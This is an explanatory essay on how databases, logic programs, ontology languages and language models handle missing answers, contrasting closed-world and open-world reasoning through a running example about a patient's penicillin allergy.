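# How Symbolic and Neural Systems Represent That No Answer Exists

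## What "no answer" can mean

A computer may have no answer to return because the event asked about never took place or because nobody recorded it, and a blank or a bare "no" can hide which is true. Symbolic systems, such as databases and logic programs, store facts in a fixed format and apply written rules to them, including rules about what to conclude when a fact is missing. Neural systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn from examples, and how they respond when an answer is missing depends mostly on their training.

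A patient, Mary, has one entry on her allergy list, latex. Her doctor wants to prescribe penicillin and asks whether she is allergic to it. The right reply could be "no", "I don't know" or something else, depending on facts that aren't on the list, such as whether anyone ever asked Mary about drug allergies.

### Knowledge bases and language models

A knowledge base is a store of facts in a fixed format that a program can search. Mary's contains the fact allergic(Mary, latex). A query is a request in the same format: allergic(Mary, penicillin)? asks for a yes or a no, and allergic(Mary, x)? asks for every substance x that fits. Many knowledge bases also have derivation rules, which produce new facts from old ones. A hospital might write

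allergic(p, penicillin) → allergic(p, amoxicillin)

because amoxicillin belongs to the penicillin family. If Mary's list contained penicillin, a program could derive the amoxicillin allergy without anyone having typed it in. From latex alone the rule yields nothing about either drug. When a query comes back empty, then, no stored fact matches it and no chain of rules leads to a match.

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through simple functions. Training adjusts the weights in small steps over many examples so that the output moves closer to the desired one. A language model is a neural network trained on text, and its basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary.

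For each token i in the vocabulary the network computes a score zᵢ, which can be any number. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Suppose that only three tokens could follow the question about Mary, with scores of 2 for "No", 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "Unknown". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A program then picks a token (the most likely one, or one at random in proportion to the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the network again. The 0.67 is the probability that the word "No" comes next in the text, not the probability that Mary has no allergy.

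### Five cases

Suppose an allergist tested Mary last year and ruled the allergy out. The claim that she is allergic is then false, and the system should answer "No, Mary is not allergic to penicillin", preferably citing the test. If it answers "unknown" instead, the doctor may repeat the test or prescribe a second-choice antibiotic unnecessarily.

If Mary had never been tested or asked about drug allergies, whether she is allergic to penicillin would be unknown to the system. The right reply would then be "I don't know", and a useful reply would add that asking Mary or getting her previous doctor's notes would settle the question. Errors are more dangerous in this case, because an unsupported "no" can lead a doctor to give penicillin to a patient who reacts to it. The system's designer decides whether to treat an unlisted allergy as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the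 open-world assumption).

Mary's record also has a field for her date of death. The field is blank because Mary is alive, and a good reply gives that reason. The same field is blank for a patient who died abroad and whose date of death nobody passed on. A clerk who thinks Mary's date is missing will look for a death certificate that does not exist. If the clerk instead assumes that the dead patient is alive, the hospital will send appointment letters to his family.

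If the doctor asks when Mary's penicillin reaction happened, and she never had one, the question has a false premise and no date would be correct. "I don't know" is also a poor reply, because the doctor will go on believing in the reaction and may write a penicillin allergy into her chart. The reply has to reject the premise by saying that Mary has never had a reaction to penicillin. This case partly overlaps with the missing date of death, since "When did Mary die?" also assumes something untrue. But a false premise is part of the question, and a better question ("Is Mary alive?") avoids it, whereas "no value" describes the field in the record, however the question is worded.

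The doctor may also want a drug rather than a fact, such as an antibiotic in the hospital's stock that treats Mary's infection, does not clash with her other medicines and does not trigger her allergies. If a program checks every drug in stock and each one fails some condition, no solution exists in that space, and the reply should name the space: "No drug in stock meets all the conditions." Without "in stock", the doctor may conclude that Mary's infection has no treatment, even when another pharmacy has one. A program that ran out of time halfway through the list can report only that it has not found a drug so far. The cases can also combine. If amoxicillin is the only drug that passes every other check, and nobody knows whether Mary tolerates penicillins, then it is unknown whether a solution exists.

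### "There is none" and "I do not know"

"Mary has no penicillin allergy" describes Mary, while "I don't know of any penicillin allergy" describes what the speaker knows and can be true even if Mary is severely allergic. An unknown fact is the only case where the reply should be purely about the speaker. For a false fact, an empty field, a false premise or an exhausted search, the reply should make a claim about the world, which someone could in principle disprove.

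The medical phrase "no known allergies" sounds like a finding about the patient, but it literally describes what people know. In FHIR, the standards body HL7's format for exchanging health records, *Resource AllergyIntolerance* distinguishes between an affirmative statement of no known allergies, a document that omits allergies as irrelevant, and a record whose allergies nobody reviewed. An empty list can have the code "not asked". For a single substance, a clinician can enter "No latex allergy", or mark an existing entry "refuted" once testing or deliberate re-exposure has ruled out the reaction with high certainty.

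"No known allergy" is more informative than a missing entry but less conclusive than a refutation. HL7 explains it in one sample record as "The patient is not aware of any allergies", which describes the patient's knowledge but implies that somebody asked. The entry can also become outdated, and HL7 warns that a clinician who adds an intolerance to grape flavour must remove "no known food allergies" from the same list. If Mary's list had "no known drug allergies" beside latex, her doctor would have some reason to lean towards "no". Her list has no such entry, and the latex entry shows only that somebody once recorded something about her allergies.

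Software makers add their own conventions. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints* describes a health-record interface in which an empty response to an allergy query means "not asked", while "no known allergies" and "no known medication allergies" each have a code. A programmer who reads the empty response as "no allergies" mistakes a patient whom nobody asked about allergies for one who has none.

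General-purpose databases have an older form of the same problem in the null, a single marker for a field with nothing in it. *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users* (Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a staff table in which the chief executive's salary is null. The executive may draw no salary, the company may keep the salary private, or the reader may have no idea why the field is null. In the paper's survey of 175 database users, who could pick several meanings, more than 85% accepted "does not apply", over 60% accepted "nothing is known about the value", and nearly 40% accepted "a value exists but is unknown". Some also took a null to be a sign of dirty data. One participant wrote that "It is impossible to know what NULL means without understanding the intent" of whoever put it there. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists and online forums,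 so the percentages are rough, but they are enough to show that users don't all read a null the same way.

A standards committee had suggested 14 interpretations of a null before SQL, the standard database query language, existed. Theorists mostly worked with one. In 1984 Imieliński and Lipski, in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, took a null to mean that the attribute applies but its value is unknown. This interpretation fits the patient who died abroad but is wrong for Mary.

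Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's public knowledge base, gives its editors separate marks instead. According to Wikimedia's *Enable support for the none (novalue) and unknown (somevalue) "special value" types*, an editor can enter an ordinary value, "somevalue" for a value that exists but that the editor doesn't specify, or "novalue" where there is none. Mary's date of death would get "novalue" and the other patient's would get "somevalue". An editor who cannot tell whether a patient is alive can use neither mark and has to leave the statement out.

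### When the question assumes something untrue

Better marks in the record do not help with a false premise, because the fault is in the question. A correct reply to such a question can still mislead. S. Jerrold Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) shows this with an imagined exchange between a user and a typical database program of the time. The user asks which students failed a course, CIS500, in spring 1977, and the program returns "Nil", the empty set. The user then asks whether anyone failed it ("No") and how many people passed ("Zero"). Finally, the user asks whether the university ran the course that spring, and the program replies "No". Every reply was accurate, but a user who had stopped after the first would have thought that the whole class had passed. Kaplan calls this behaviour "stonewalling".

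Kaplan's explanation is that, by convention, people in a cooperative conversation ask a question only if, as far as they know, more than one direct answer could be right. Someone who knew that nobody had taught CIS500 would also know that nobody had failed it, and would have no reason to ask. Asking therefore implies a belief that the course took place, and a reply that doesn't challenge that belief tacitly confirms it.

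Two definitions make this exact. Let a question Q have the direct answers A₁, A₂ and so on. A proposition P is a presupposition of Q if every pair (Q, Aᵢ) entails P. It is a presumption of Q if every pair but one entails it. "When did Mary's penicillin reaction happen?" presupposes a reaction, since any date entails one, and if there was no reaction then no direct answer is correct. "Did Mary test positive for a penicillin allergy?" merely presumes that somebody tested her. "Yes" entails a test and "no" does not. So "no" is a correct answer about a Mary whom nobody tested, and it misleads in the same way as "Nil", because the doctor will take it for a negative result. (Linguists normally ask more of a presupposition, namely that it survive when the answer is negated. Kaplan notes the extra condition and sets it aside.)

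Kaplan built a remedy into CO-OP, a query program he later described in *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982). CO-OP turns a question into a graph whose nodes are the sets of things the question mentions and whose links are the relations between them. For "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" the nodes are students, Fs, courses and Linguistics, linked in a row. The program runs the whole query first. If the query returns anything, CO-OP prints the result, and the premises need no checking. If it returns nothing, CO-OP runs each smaller connected piece of the graph, nine in this example, as a separate query to find any that are also empty.

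Suppose the database contains no linguistics courses. The piece "Linguistics courses" is empty, and so is any larger piece that includes it, such as "Fs in Linguistics courses". CO-OP reports only the smallest empty piece, replying, "I don't know of any linguistics courses." When every piece has members and only the whole is empty, CO-OP finds no false premise and gives a plain negative. For example, in a sample session on a working database at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, it found nothing in numerical methods that NASA headquarters sponsored and offered a list of the agency's other projects instead.

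The method works from the wording of the question, so it can move from one database to another without changes, but it can miss presumptions that the wording doesn't state. One of Kaplan's examples, "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?", presumes that the banquet had hard liquor. No piece of the graph would test that, because nothing in the sentence names liquor. To catch it, a program would need information about what goes into a Bloody Mary.

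The phrasing of CO-OP's replies is harder to defend. "I don't know of any linguistics courses" is a statement about the speaker, yet Kaplan holds that every such reply entails the direct answer, "none". It does so only if the database lists every linguistics course. If a clerk has not yet entered this term's courses, CO-OP's reply leads the user to give up a true premise.

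## Treating what is not stated as false

A user of CO-OP could safely take "I don't know of any linguistics courses" to mean "there are none" if somebody guaranteed that the database listed every course. People rely on the same kind of guarantee when they conclude that no train runs because the timetable doesn't list one. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, made this inference a rule of logic called the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats a fact as false if it cannot derive it.

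### Reiter's rule

A ground atom is a single basic claim about named things, with no variables in it, such as allergic(Mary, penicillin). A knowledge base entails a statement if the statement is true in every situation that makes all the stored facts and rules true. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", the entailed statements are exactly those with a proof, so "entail" and "derive" come to the same thing. Reiter's rule enlarges a knowledge base KB as follows:

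CWA(KB) = KB ∪ {¬A : A is a ground atom that KB does not entail}

Here ¬ means "not" and ∪ joins two sets. The program answers queries from the enlarged set.

Suppose Mary's knowledge base names only one patient, Mary, and three substances: latex, penicillin and amoxicillin. It records her latex allergy and a rule that anyone allergic to penicillin is also allergic to amoxicillin. Of the three possible ground atoms, one for each substance, only allergic(Mary, latex) follows. The closed-world assumption therefore adds ¬allergic(Mary, penicillin) and ¬allergic(Mary, amoxicillin), and the answer to the doctor's question is "no". If a nurse later records a penicillin allergy, the rule yields an amoxicillin allergy too, and both negations disappear. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can cancel an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

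The rule has to depend on what follows from the knowledge base, not just on what is stated in it. After the nurse's addition, a program that negated every atom missing from the list would treat the amoxicillin allergy as false, even though the program's own rule implies it.

Reiter argues for the closed-world assumption mostly because it avoids having to store negative facts. In one example, a database has four teachers, three students and four facts about who teaches whom. A user asks which teachers do not teach student B. Under ordinary logic the query returns nobody, since no stored fact rules anyone out. To get the expected answer, teachers c and d, someone would have to enter eight negative facts beside the four positive ones. A hospital with 10,000 patients and 500 substances would need nearly five million. Under the closed-world assumption, nobody has to enter or compute these facts.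 Reiter showed that for simple queries on a consistent database, the program can find the teachers who do teach B and remove them from the list of all teachers.

He also acknowledged that leaving the negatives implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". Under the rule, every ground atom is either true or false, so a program that follows it can never answer "unknown".

Two further assumptions usually come with this one. The unique names assumption is that different names denote different things. It fails for benzylpenicillin and penicillin G, which are the same drug. If Mary's list had the first name and the doctor asked about the second, a program would find no match and answer "no", unless someone had recorded that the names are equivalent. The second assumption is domain closure, which Reiter (1981) states in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*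 as the assumption that the individuals in the database "are all and only the existing individuals". Without it, answering "no" for every drug the program can name would not establish that Mary has no drug allergy, because she might react to a trial drug that the hospital's vocabulary lacks.

### When the assumption contradicts itself

Mary once came out in a rash after taking penicillin and ibuprofen together, let us say, and her doctor recorded that she is allergic to one or the other:

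allergic(Mary, penicillin) or allergic(Mary, ibuprofen)

The doctor's note entails neither allergy, since either drug could be the cause. The closed-world assumption therefore adds "not allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to ibuprofen". Each addition is compatible with the note, but together they contradict it. In standard logic a contradiction entails every statement, so the program could now prove anything, including both that Mary is allergic to penicillin and that she isn't.

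Reiter proved that the closed-world assumption keeps a consistent knowledge base consistent if it consists of Horn clauses. A Horn clause is a fact, a rule with a single conclusion whose conditions are joined by "and", or a rule with no conclusion that forbids a combination of conditions, such as a patient being both alive and dead.

To see why, let M be the set of facts obtained by starting with the stored facts and applying every rule whose conditions are met until nothing new appears. Consider a world in which the atoms in M are true and all others are false. Every rule holds in that world, because whenever a rule's conditions are in M, its conclusion is too. The prohibitions also hold, because if M broke one, the original facts and rules would already have been inconsistent. The closed-world assumption negates exactly the atoms outside M, which are false in this world. The facts, rules,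 prohibitions and added negations are therefore all true in the same world, so no contradiction can follow from them.

The doctor's note about the rash has no such set. The smallest worlds that satisfy it contain one allergy each, and their intersection, which is empty, does not satisfy it. Horn form is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. For example, if a test confirmed the penicillin allergy, the program would derive it and negate only the ibuprofen allergy, without contradiction. Later logicians weakened the assumption so that it negates an atom only if the atom is false in every smallest world. Without the test, this leaves both allergies possible, as a doctor would want.

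### Negation as failure

A program needs a way to establish that a fact doesn't follow. Prolog, a programming language from the 1970s in which programs consist of facts and rules, uses negation as failure: it tries to prove A, and if every attempt fails, it accepts "not A". Programmers can put such a "not" among the conditions of a rule. Take this small program:

- allergic(Mary, latex)
- allergic(Mary, amoxicillin) if allergic(Mary, penicillin)
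- may_take(Mary, amoxicillin) if not allergic(Mary, amoxicillin)

The doctor asks whether Mary may take amoxicillin. Prolog finds the rule for may_take and replaces the question with the rule's condition, "not allergic(Mary, amoxicillin)". Because of the "not", it starts a separate search for a proof of allergic(Mary, amoxicillin). The only rule that could prove this requires Mary to be allergic to penicillin. No fact or rule has allergic(Mary, penicillin) as its conclusion, so the search fails. The negated condition therefore holds, and since the may_take rule has no other condition, Prolog answers "yes".

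It isn't obvious what justifies the step from a failed search to a negative fact. The "if" rules alone don't, since they would all be true even if Mary were allergic to everything and could take everything. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, argued that whoever writes such a program implicitly intends something stronger, which he called the completed database. To obtain it, one collects all the rules with the same conclusion, joins their conditions with "or", and replaces "if" with "if and only if" (written ↔). An atom that no rule concludes becomes equivalent to "false". Mary's program turns into:

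- allergic(Mary, latex) ↔ true
- allergic(Mary, penicillin) ↔ false
- allergic(Mary, amoxicillin) ↔ allergic(Mary, penicillin)
- may_take(Mary, amoxicillin) ↔ ¬allergic(Mary, amoxicillin)

Ordinary logic is now enough to conclude that Mary is not allergic to penicillin, hence not to amoxicillin, and so may take it. For rules with variables, the completion also needs axioms stating that different names denote different things. Otherwise "penicillin" could be another name for latex, and it would not follow that Mary is not allergic to penicillin.

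Clark showed that negation as failure yields only negative facts that follow from the completed database. Jaffar and colleagues (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn programs: if the completed database entails "not A" for a ground atom A, then a search for A can establish "not A" by failing after finitely many steps.

Prolog breaks the guarantee by testing negated conditions that still contain a variable, which Clark's version of the rule forbids. Suppose the doctor asks for any drug x that Mary may take, and the programmer has written "may_take(Mary, x) if not allergic(Mary, x) and in_stock(x)". Prolog works through the conditions from left to right, so it reaches "not allergic(Mary, x)" before x stands for a particular drug. It looks for any allergy, finds latex, and the test fails. Prolog then reports that no drug is suitable, even if many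 suitable drugs are in stock. If the stock condition came first, x would already stand for a particular drug and the test would work. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, trace such errors to the testing of negated conditions that still contain a variable.

### Searches that never end

A search supports a "no" only if it finishes without finding a proof. Suppose a pharmacist adds the reverse of the amoxicillin rule, so that an amoxicillin allergy also implies a penicillin allergy. To prove a penicillin allergy, Prolog now looks for an amoxicillin allergy, and to prove that, it looks for a penicillin allergy again. It repeats this loop until someone stops it or it runs out of memory.

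Reiter's rule and Clark's completion give different results here. Neither allergy is derivable, so under Reiter's rule both are false. Clark's completion implies only that Mary has one allergy if and only if she has the other, which would also be true if she had both. The textbook chapter *Complete Knowledge Assumption* discusses the simplest loop, "p if p", and concludes that a sound procedure should not infer "not p", because the completion doesn't entail it.

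A smarter program could notice that it has returned to the same goal. For a knowledge base like Mary's, with finitely many names and no way of constructing new ones, a program can always settle the matter by deriving everything it can and then stopping. This stops working when rules introduce new individuals. Given the rule "every person has a mother, who is a person", a program that fills in missing individuals would create a mother for Mary, then a grandmother, and never finish. Doing and Wisnesky (2024) point out in *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* that no general method can determine whether such a process will stop.

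No procedure can confirm every case of non-derivability in first-order logic as a whole. Derivability can always be confirmed, because a proof is a finite text and a program can generate all possible proofs, shortest first, and check each one. If a statement is derivable, the program eventually finds its proof. If it isn't, the program runs forever, and the search so far never rules out a later proof.

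No procedure can confirm, for every underivable statement, that it is underivable. If one existed, running it alongside the proof generator would settle whether any given statement is derivable. First-order rules can describe any computer program step by step, so that "this program stops" is derivable exactly when the program does stop. The combined method would therefore predict, for every program, whether it ever stops. Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that no method can do this. With such a predictor, a programmer could write a program that applies the predictor to its own text, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

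Apt and Bol note that the obstacle remains even for logic programs without negation. They present Clark's rule as the workable substitute. It replaces the condition "A cannot be proved", which a program may be unable to establish, with "the search for A failed after finitely many steps", which a program can observe. As a result, the rule never answers "no" for some statements that cannot be derived, such as p in the program "p if p".

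### Rules that depend on what is missing

Rules that contain "not" create a circular dependency, because which rules apply depends on what the program cannot derive, which in turn depends on which rules apply. Reiter's original rule, the closed-world assumption, does not solve this problem. Ordinary logic treats "p if not q" as equivalent to "p or q", from which neither atom can be derived, so the assumption negates both and produces the same contradiction as in the example of Mary's rash. Given the same program, Prolog fails to find q and concludes p, without contradiction.

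*The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) proposed guessing which atoms are true and testing whether the program then derives exactly those atoms. The guess is a set M of atoms, with all other atoms assumed false. The test deletes every rule with a condition "not B" where B is in M, since that condition fails. It then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, since they hold. The simplified program has no negation, so one can derive its consequences in the ordinary way. If they are exactly M, then M is a stable model.

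The one-rule program "p if not q", which has the same form as "Mary may take penicillin if she is not allergic to it", has a single stable model, in which p is true and q is false. For the guess {p}, q is not in the set, so the condition "not q" holds and is removed, which leaves p as a plain fact. The consequences are {p}, the same as the guess, so {p} is stable. The empty guess fails because the simplified program again yields p, which is not in the guess. The guesses {q} and {p, q} fail because they contain q, which deletes the rule and leaves nothing to derive.

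Adding the reverse rule gives the program "p if not q" and "q if not p". If M is {p}, the rule for q disappears, the rule for p becomes a fact, and the consequences are {p}. By symmetry, {q} also works. A hospital guideline could easily have this form, with one line recommending penicillin unless the patient gets azithromycin and another recommending azithromycin unless the patient gets penicillin. Either choice is coherent, and the rules give no reason to prefer one.

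The program "p if not p" has no stable model. The guess {p} deletes the rule, so p no longer follows. The empty guess turns the rule into the fact p, which was not in the guess. The program's completion has no model either, since "p ↔ ¬p" is a contradiction.

Gelfond and Lifschitz applied their definition only to programs with exactly one stable model, which fixed the correct answer to each query. Programmers later found a use for programs with several stable models or none. Lifschitz recounts in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that sophisticated software for generating stable models became the basis of answer set programming, where each stable model is one solution to a problem. Even the paradoxical rule is useful there. If p occurs nowhere else, "p if amoxicillin is the chosen drug and not p" excludes every solution that uses amoxicillin. When the doctor searches the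 stock for a suitable antibiotic, a program with no stable models means that no drug in stock meets the conditions.

*The well-founded semantics for general logic programs* (1991), by Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf, gives every program a single model but allows atoms in it to be undefined as well as true or false. Roughly, the method marks an atom true when all the conditions of some rule for it are established. It marks a group of atoms false when every rule for them either has a condition that already fails or relies on an atom in the group, so that the atoms could only support each other. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more atoms, and the rest are undefined.

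Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model* illustrates this with a board game in which a position is winning if the player can move from it to a position that is not winning. The only moves are from c to d, from a to b and from b to a. Position d has no moves, so it is not winning, and c is winning because it leads to d. Whether a is winning depends on b and vice versa, so both are undefined. This is sensible, because two players could move between a and b forever. The same program has two stable models, one in which a is winning and b is not, and one in which the reverse is true.

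The accounts differ as follows on the small programs above:

| Program | Completion | Stable models | Well-founded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| p if not q | p true, q false | {p} | p true, q false |
| p if not q; q if not p | exactly one of p and q is true | {p} and {q} | both undefined |
| p if not p | contradiction | none | p undefined |
| p if p | p may be true or false | the empty set, so p is false | p false |

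The value "undefined" marks atoms that the rules make circular through "not", however good the data are, so it does not serve as the missing "unknown". Mary's penicillin allergy involves no such circle, and no rule or fact supports it, so it is false in the well-founded semantics, in the only stable model and in the completion. More refined treatments of negation therefore still make an unrecorded allergy false.

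### How much a closed-world "no" is worth

An advantage of the assumption is that it gives definite answers, and the same facts and rules always support the same "no". A pharmacist who doubts a "no" can check the list and the rules by hand, and a single overlooked entry is enough to overturn the answer.

But the theorems behind these methods only relate an answer to the database. Reiter's result shows that the added negatives don't contradict the stored facts, and Clark's shows that they follow from the completed rules. Mary's original list meets every condition: it is a consistent set of Horn clauses, and the search ends after a few steps. If she nearly died of a penicillin reaction as a child and the hospital never heard about it, the program still answers "no", just as it would for a patient whom an allergist has cleared.

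Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are allergic to penicillin and that the lists contain 80 of those allergies. The program answers "no" for 920 patients and is wrong about 20 of them. Only about 2% of its negative answers are false, but they affect a fifth of the allergic patients, whom the question was meant to protect. These errors come from gaps in the lists, so better record-keeping would reduce them but better reasoning would not.

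In a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, Imieliński (1999) credited the paper with observing that the closed and open readings of a database are "equally reasonable". That seems right for databases in general, but one reading is often better for a particular list. In Reiter's example of an airline's database, the lack of an entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 is good evidence that the flight doesn't connect the two cities, because the airline decides which flights exist and has every reason to list them. Mary's allergies have to be discovered, so her list can only be as complete as the questions people have asked her. A designer can allow for this difference with local closure, which closes only the lists that someone has declared complete.

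The risk is greatest when the negation is part of a rule. A careful doctor who reads "no penicillin allergy" may wonder whether anybody asked. But if the program reports "Mary may take amoxicillin", it has turned a missing entry into a recommendation, and nothing in the wording prompts the doctor to check. For such a rule, the hospital could require explicit negation, meaning a recorded finding that Mary is not allergic, before the program recommends the drug.

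## Leaving the unstated unknown, and stating negatives outright

Until someone records whether Mary is allergic to penicillin, the program should answer that it is unknown. The open-world assumption prescribes this answer for every question that the stored facts and rules don't settle. The program can answer "no" only on the basis of negative information, which someone must add to the knowledge base in machine-readable form.

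### Certain answers

A possible world is a complete description of the facts, in which every ground atom is either true or false. If penicillin is the only substance in doubt, two worlds are compatible with Mary's list:

- Mary is allergic to latex but not to penicillin.
- Mary is allergic to both.

An answer is certain if it holds in every world compatible with the data. "Yes" is certain for latex. For penicillin, neither "yes" nor "no" is certain, so the answer is "unknown". The closed-world assumption discards the world with both allergies, so it yields "no" for penicillin.

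When a query returns a list, the certain answers are the items that are on the list in every world:

cert(Q, D) = ⋂ {Q(W) : W is a world compatible with D}

Here D is the data, Q(W) is the result of the query in world W, and ⋂ keeps only what all the results share. "What is Mary allergic to?" returns {latex} in one world and {latex, penicillin} in the other, so the certain answer is latex. "Which of the two does she tolerate?" returns {penicillin} in one world and nothing in the other, so the certain answer is empty. The data don't show that she tolerates either, but she may still tolerate penicillin.

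The doctor's note that Mary is allergic to penicillin or ibuprofen led to a contradiction under the closed-world assumption, but it causes none under the open-world assumption. The note fits three possible worlds, in which Mary is allergic to only penicillin, only ibuprofen, or both. Neither allergy is certain, but Mary certainly has at least one drug allergy, because that is true in all three worlds. A program that labelled each allergy "unknown" and then combined the labels would miss this conclusion.

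Adding facts never overturns a certain answer. Each new fact only removes the worlds in which it is false, so whatever held in all the old worlds holds in all the remaining ones. If a nurse records a penicillin allergy, the answer for latex stays "yes" and the answer for penicillin changes from "unknown" to "yes". Under the closed-world assumption, the answer for penicillin would change from "no" to "yes", perhaps after the doctor had acted on the "no".

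The guarantee holds when facts are added but not when they are corrected. If the latex entry was a typing error, deleting it brings back worlds without a latex allergy, so the allergy is no longer certain. If a new fact contradicts an old one, no world fits the data, and every statement trivially counts as certain. A program therefore has to check that its data are consistent before it relies on certain answers.

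### Two kinds of "not"

Logic programmers illustrate explicit negation with a school bus at a railway crossing, an example that Schweimeier and Schroeder, in *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, credit to John McCarthy. The bus may cross if no train is approaching. A programmer can write this as either of two rules:

- cross if not train
- cross if ¬train

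The word "not" stands for negation as failure and the sign ¬ for explicit negation. With "not", the bus may cross whenever the program fails to prove that a train is coming. Schweimeier and Schroeder call this dangerous, because the proof also fails when something blocks the driver's view. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) adds the case of a faulty sensor that sends no signal. With ¬, the bus may cross only if the program can prove that no train is coming, for instance because sensors report a clear track.

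Gelfond and Lifschitz's stable models supported only the answers "yes" and "no". In 1991 they added explicit negation, using definitions that Lierler (2024) sets out in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*. An answer set is like a stable model but can contain negated atoms as well as atoms, though never both A and ¬A. When a program has exactly one answer set, the reply to the query A is "yes" if the set contains A, "no" if it contains ¬A and "unknown" if it contains neither. Mary's answer set contains only allergic(Mary, latex), so the reply to whether she is allergic to penicillin is "unknown".

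Lierler interprets "unknown" as meaning that A is true in some of the situations still possible and false in others. This makes answer sets resemble certain answers, but the two differ because answer-set rules work only from condition to conclusion. Suppose a penicillin allergy implies an amoxicillin allergy, and a test shows that Mary is not allergic to amoxicillin. In ordinary logic, it follows that she is not allergic to penicillin, so "no" is a certain answer. The answer-set program returns "unknown" unless the programmer adds the reverse rule, ¬allergic(Mary, penicillin) if ¬allergic(Mary, amoxicillin).

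Explicit negation takes little extra machinery. Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming* that solvers normally treat ¬train as a new atom, train′, and add a constraint that train and train′ cannot both be true. The same kind of constraint can catch contradictory hospital records. If an allergist records that Mary has no penicillin allergy and a clerk later copies an old penicillin allergy into her chart, the program has no answer set, and somebody has to find out which entry is wrong. Under the closed-world assumption, the clerk's entry would replace the "no" without signalling a conflict.

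A rule can also apply when something is unknown. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates* (2014) has a version of the crossing with three rules: cross if ¬train, wait if train, and listen if neither is provable. The paper uses it to show that withdrawing a fact differs from denying it. After a train passes, "train" should no longer hold, but replacing it with "¬train" would send the traveller across, possibly in front of another train. The safe update removes "train" and adds nothing, so the traveller stops and listens.

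A deleted entry is poor evidence of a negative. Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Statements Considered Useful*, examined 1,000 statements about people that disappeared from Wikidata between January 2017 and January 2018. More than 82% disappeared because of rewording, category changes and similar housekeeping, and editors had restored another 15% a year later. Only 3% were real negations, mostly minor ones such as corrected birth dates. Similarly, if somebody removes penicillin from a patient's allergy list, the deletion alone does not show whether a test ruled out the allergy or the entry moved to another file.

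The two negations can also work together. Gelfond and Lifschitz express the closed-world assumption for a single relation p as one rule:

¬p if not p

A programmer can add this rule only for relations where it is justified, or attach a condition to it. In one of Schweimeier and Schroeder's programs, the driver may conclude ¬train from the lack of evidence for a train only if the driver is wearing glasses. The equivalent for Mary would be "¬allergic(Mary, penicillin) if not allergic(Mary, penicillin) and somebody asked her about penicillin". The program still infers "no" from a missing entry, but the rule now includes the reason for trusting that inference, and a pharmacist can challenge that reason.

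### Negative statements in OWL

The Web Ontology Language, OWL, is a standard for publishing facts and rules on the web so that programs can combine them. It follows the open-world assumption, since no website can claim to hold everything. A publisher who knows that something is false can say so directly:

NegativeObjectPropertyAssertion(:allergicTo :Mary :penicillin)

Arnaout and colleagues call a negative statement grounded if it names both things in the relation. A universal negative statement, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio has never been married", excludes every possible spouse at once. OWL expresses the universal kind by restricting all of a person's spouses to owl:Nothing, the class with no members.

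For Mary, a claim of no allergies at all would contradict her latex entry. A publisher can limit the claim to drugs by stating that everything Mary is allergic to lies outside the class of drugs:

ClassAssertion(ObjectAllValuesFrom(:allergicTo ObjectComplementOf(:Drug)) :Mary)

If a knowledge base states that Mary is allergic to no drug and lists penicillin as a drug, a reasoning program can derive that she is not allergic to penicillin. The first statement covers every drug, including any that the hospital adds later, so a publisher should write it only on very good evidence.

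Some negatives follow from general rules. In an example from Arnaout and colleagues, each person has only one birthplace, so someone born in France was not born in Italy. In OWL this works only if the knowledge base also states that France and Italy are different, because OWL does not make the unique names assumption. Without that statement, a program that found both birthplaces for one person would infer that "France" and "Italy" name the same place.

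Publishers have rarely used these features for individual facts. According to Arnaout and colleagues, publishers use OWL mainly to describe classes and general rules, and popular knowledge bases contain almost only positive statements.

### Nulls in SQL

Ordinary databases have their own version of "unknown", which began with an early proposal by Edgar Codd, who invented the relational model that SQL is based on. A comparison in SQL yields UNKNOWN if either side is null, and TRUE or FALSE otherwise. The IS NULL test is an exception and always yields TRUE or FALSE. With the values ranked FALSE < UNKNOWN < TRUE, AND takes the lower of two values, OR takes the higher, and NOT swaps TRUE with FALSE and leaves UNKNOWN unchanged. A query returns only the rows for which its condition is TRUE.

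Suppose Mary remembers reacting to a tablet but not which one, and a nurse adds a second row to her allergies with a null for the substance. The doctor then asks for the drugs in stock that are not on her list:

```
SELECT drug FROM stock
WHERE drug NOT IN
  (SELECT substance FROM allergies WHERE patient = 'Mary')
```

For azithromycin, SQL evaluates the condition as follows:

NOT (azithromycin = latex OR azithromycin = NULL)
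= NOT (FALSE OR UNKNOWN)
= NOT UNKNOWN
= UNKNOWN

Azithromycin therefore drops out, and so does every other drug, for the same reason. One null has emptied the result.

The empty result is correct as a list of certain answers, because any drug in stock could be the forgotten tablet. But the doctor may take it to mean that no drug in stock is suitable, rather than that none is known to be suitable. If the null is there only because someone left a form unfinished, the result is empty for no good reason.

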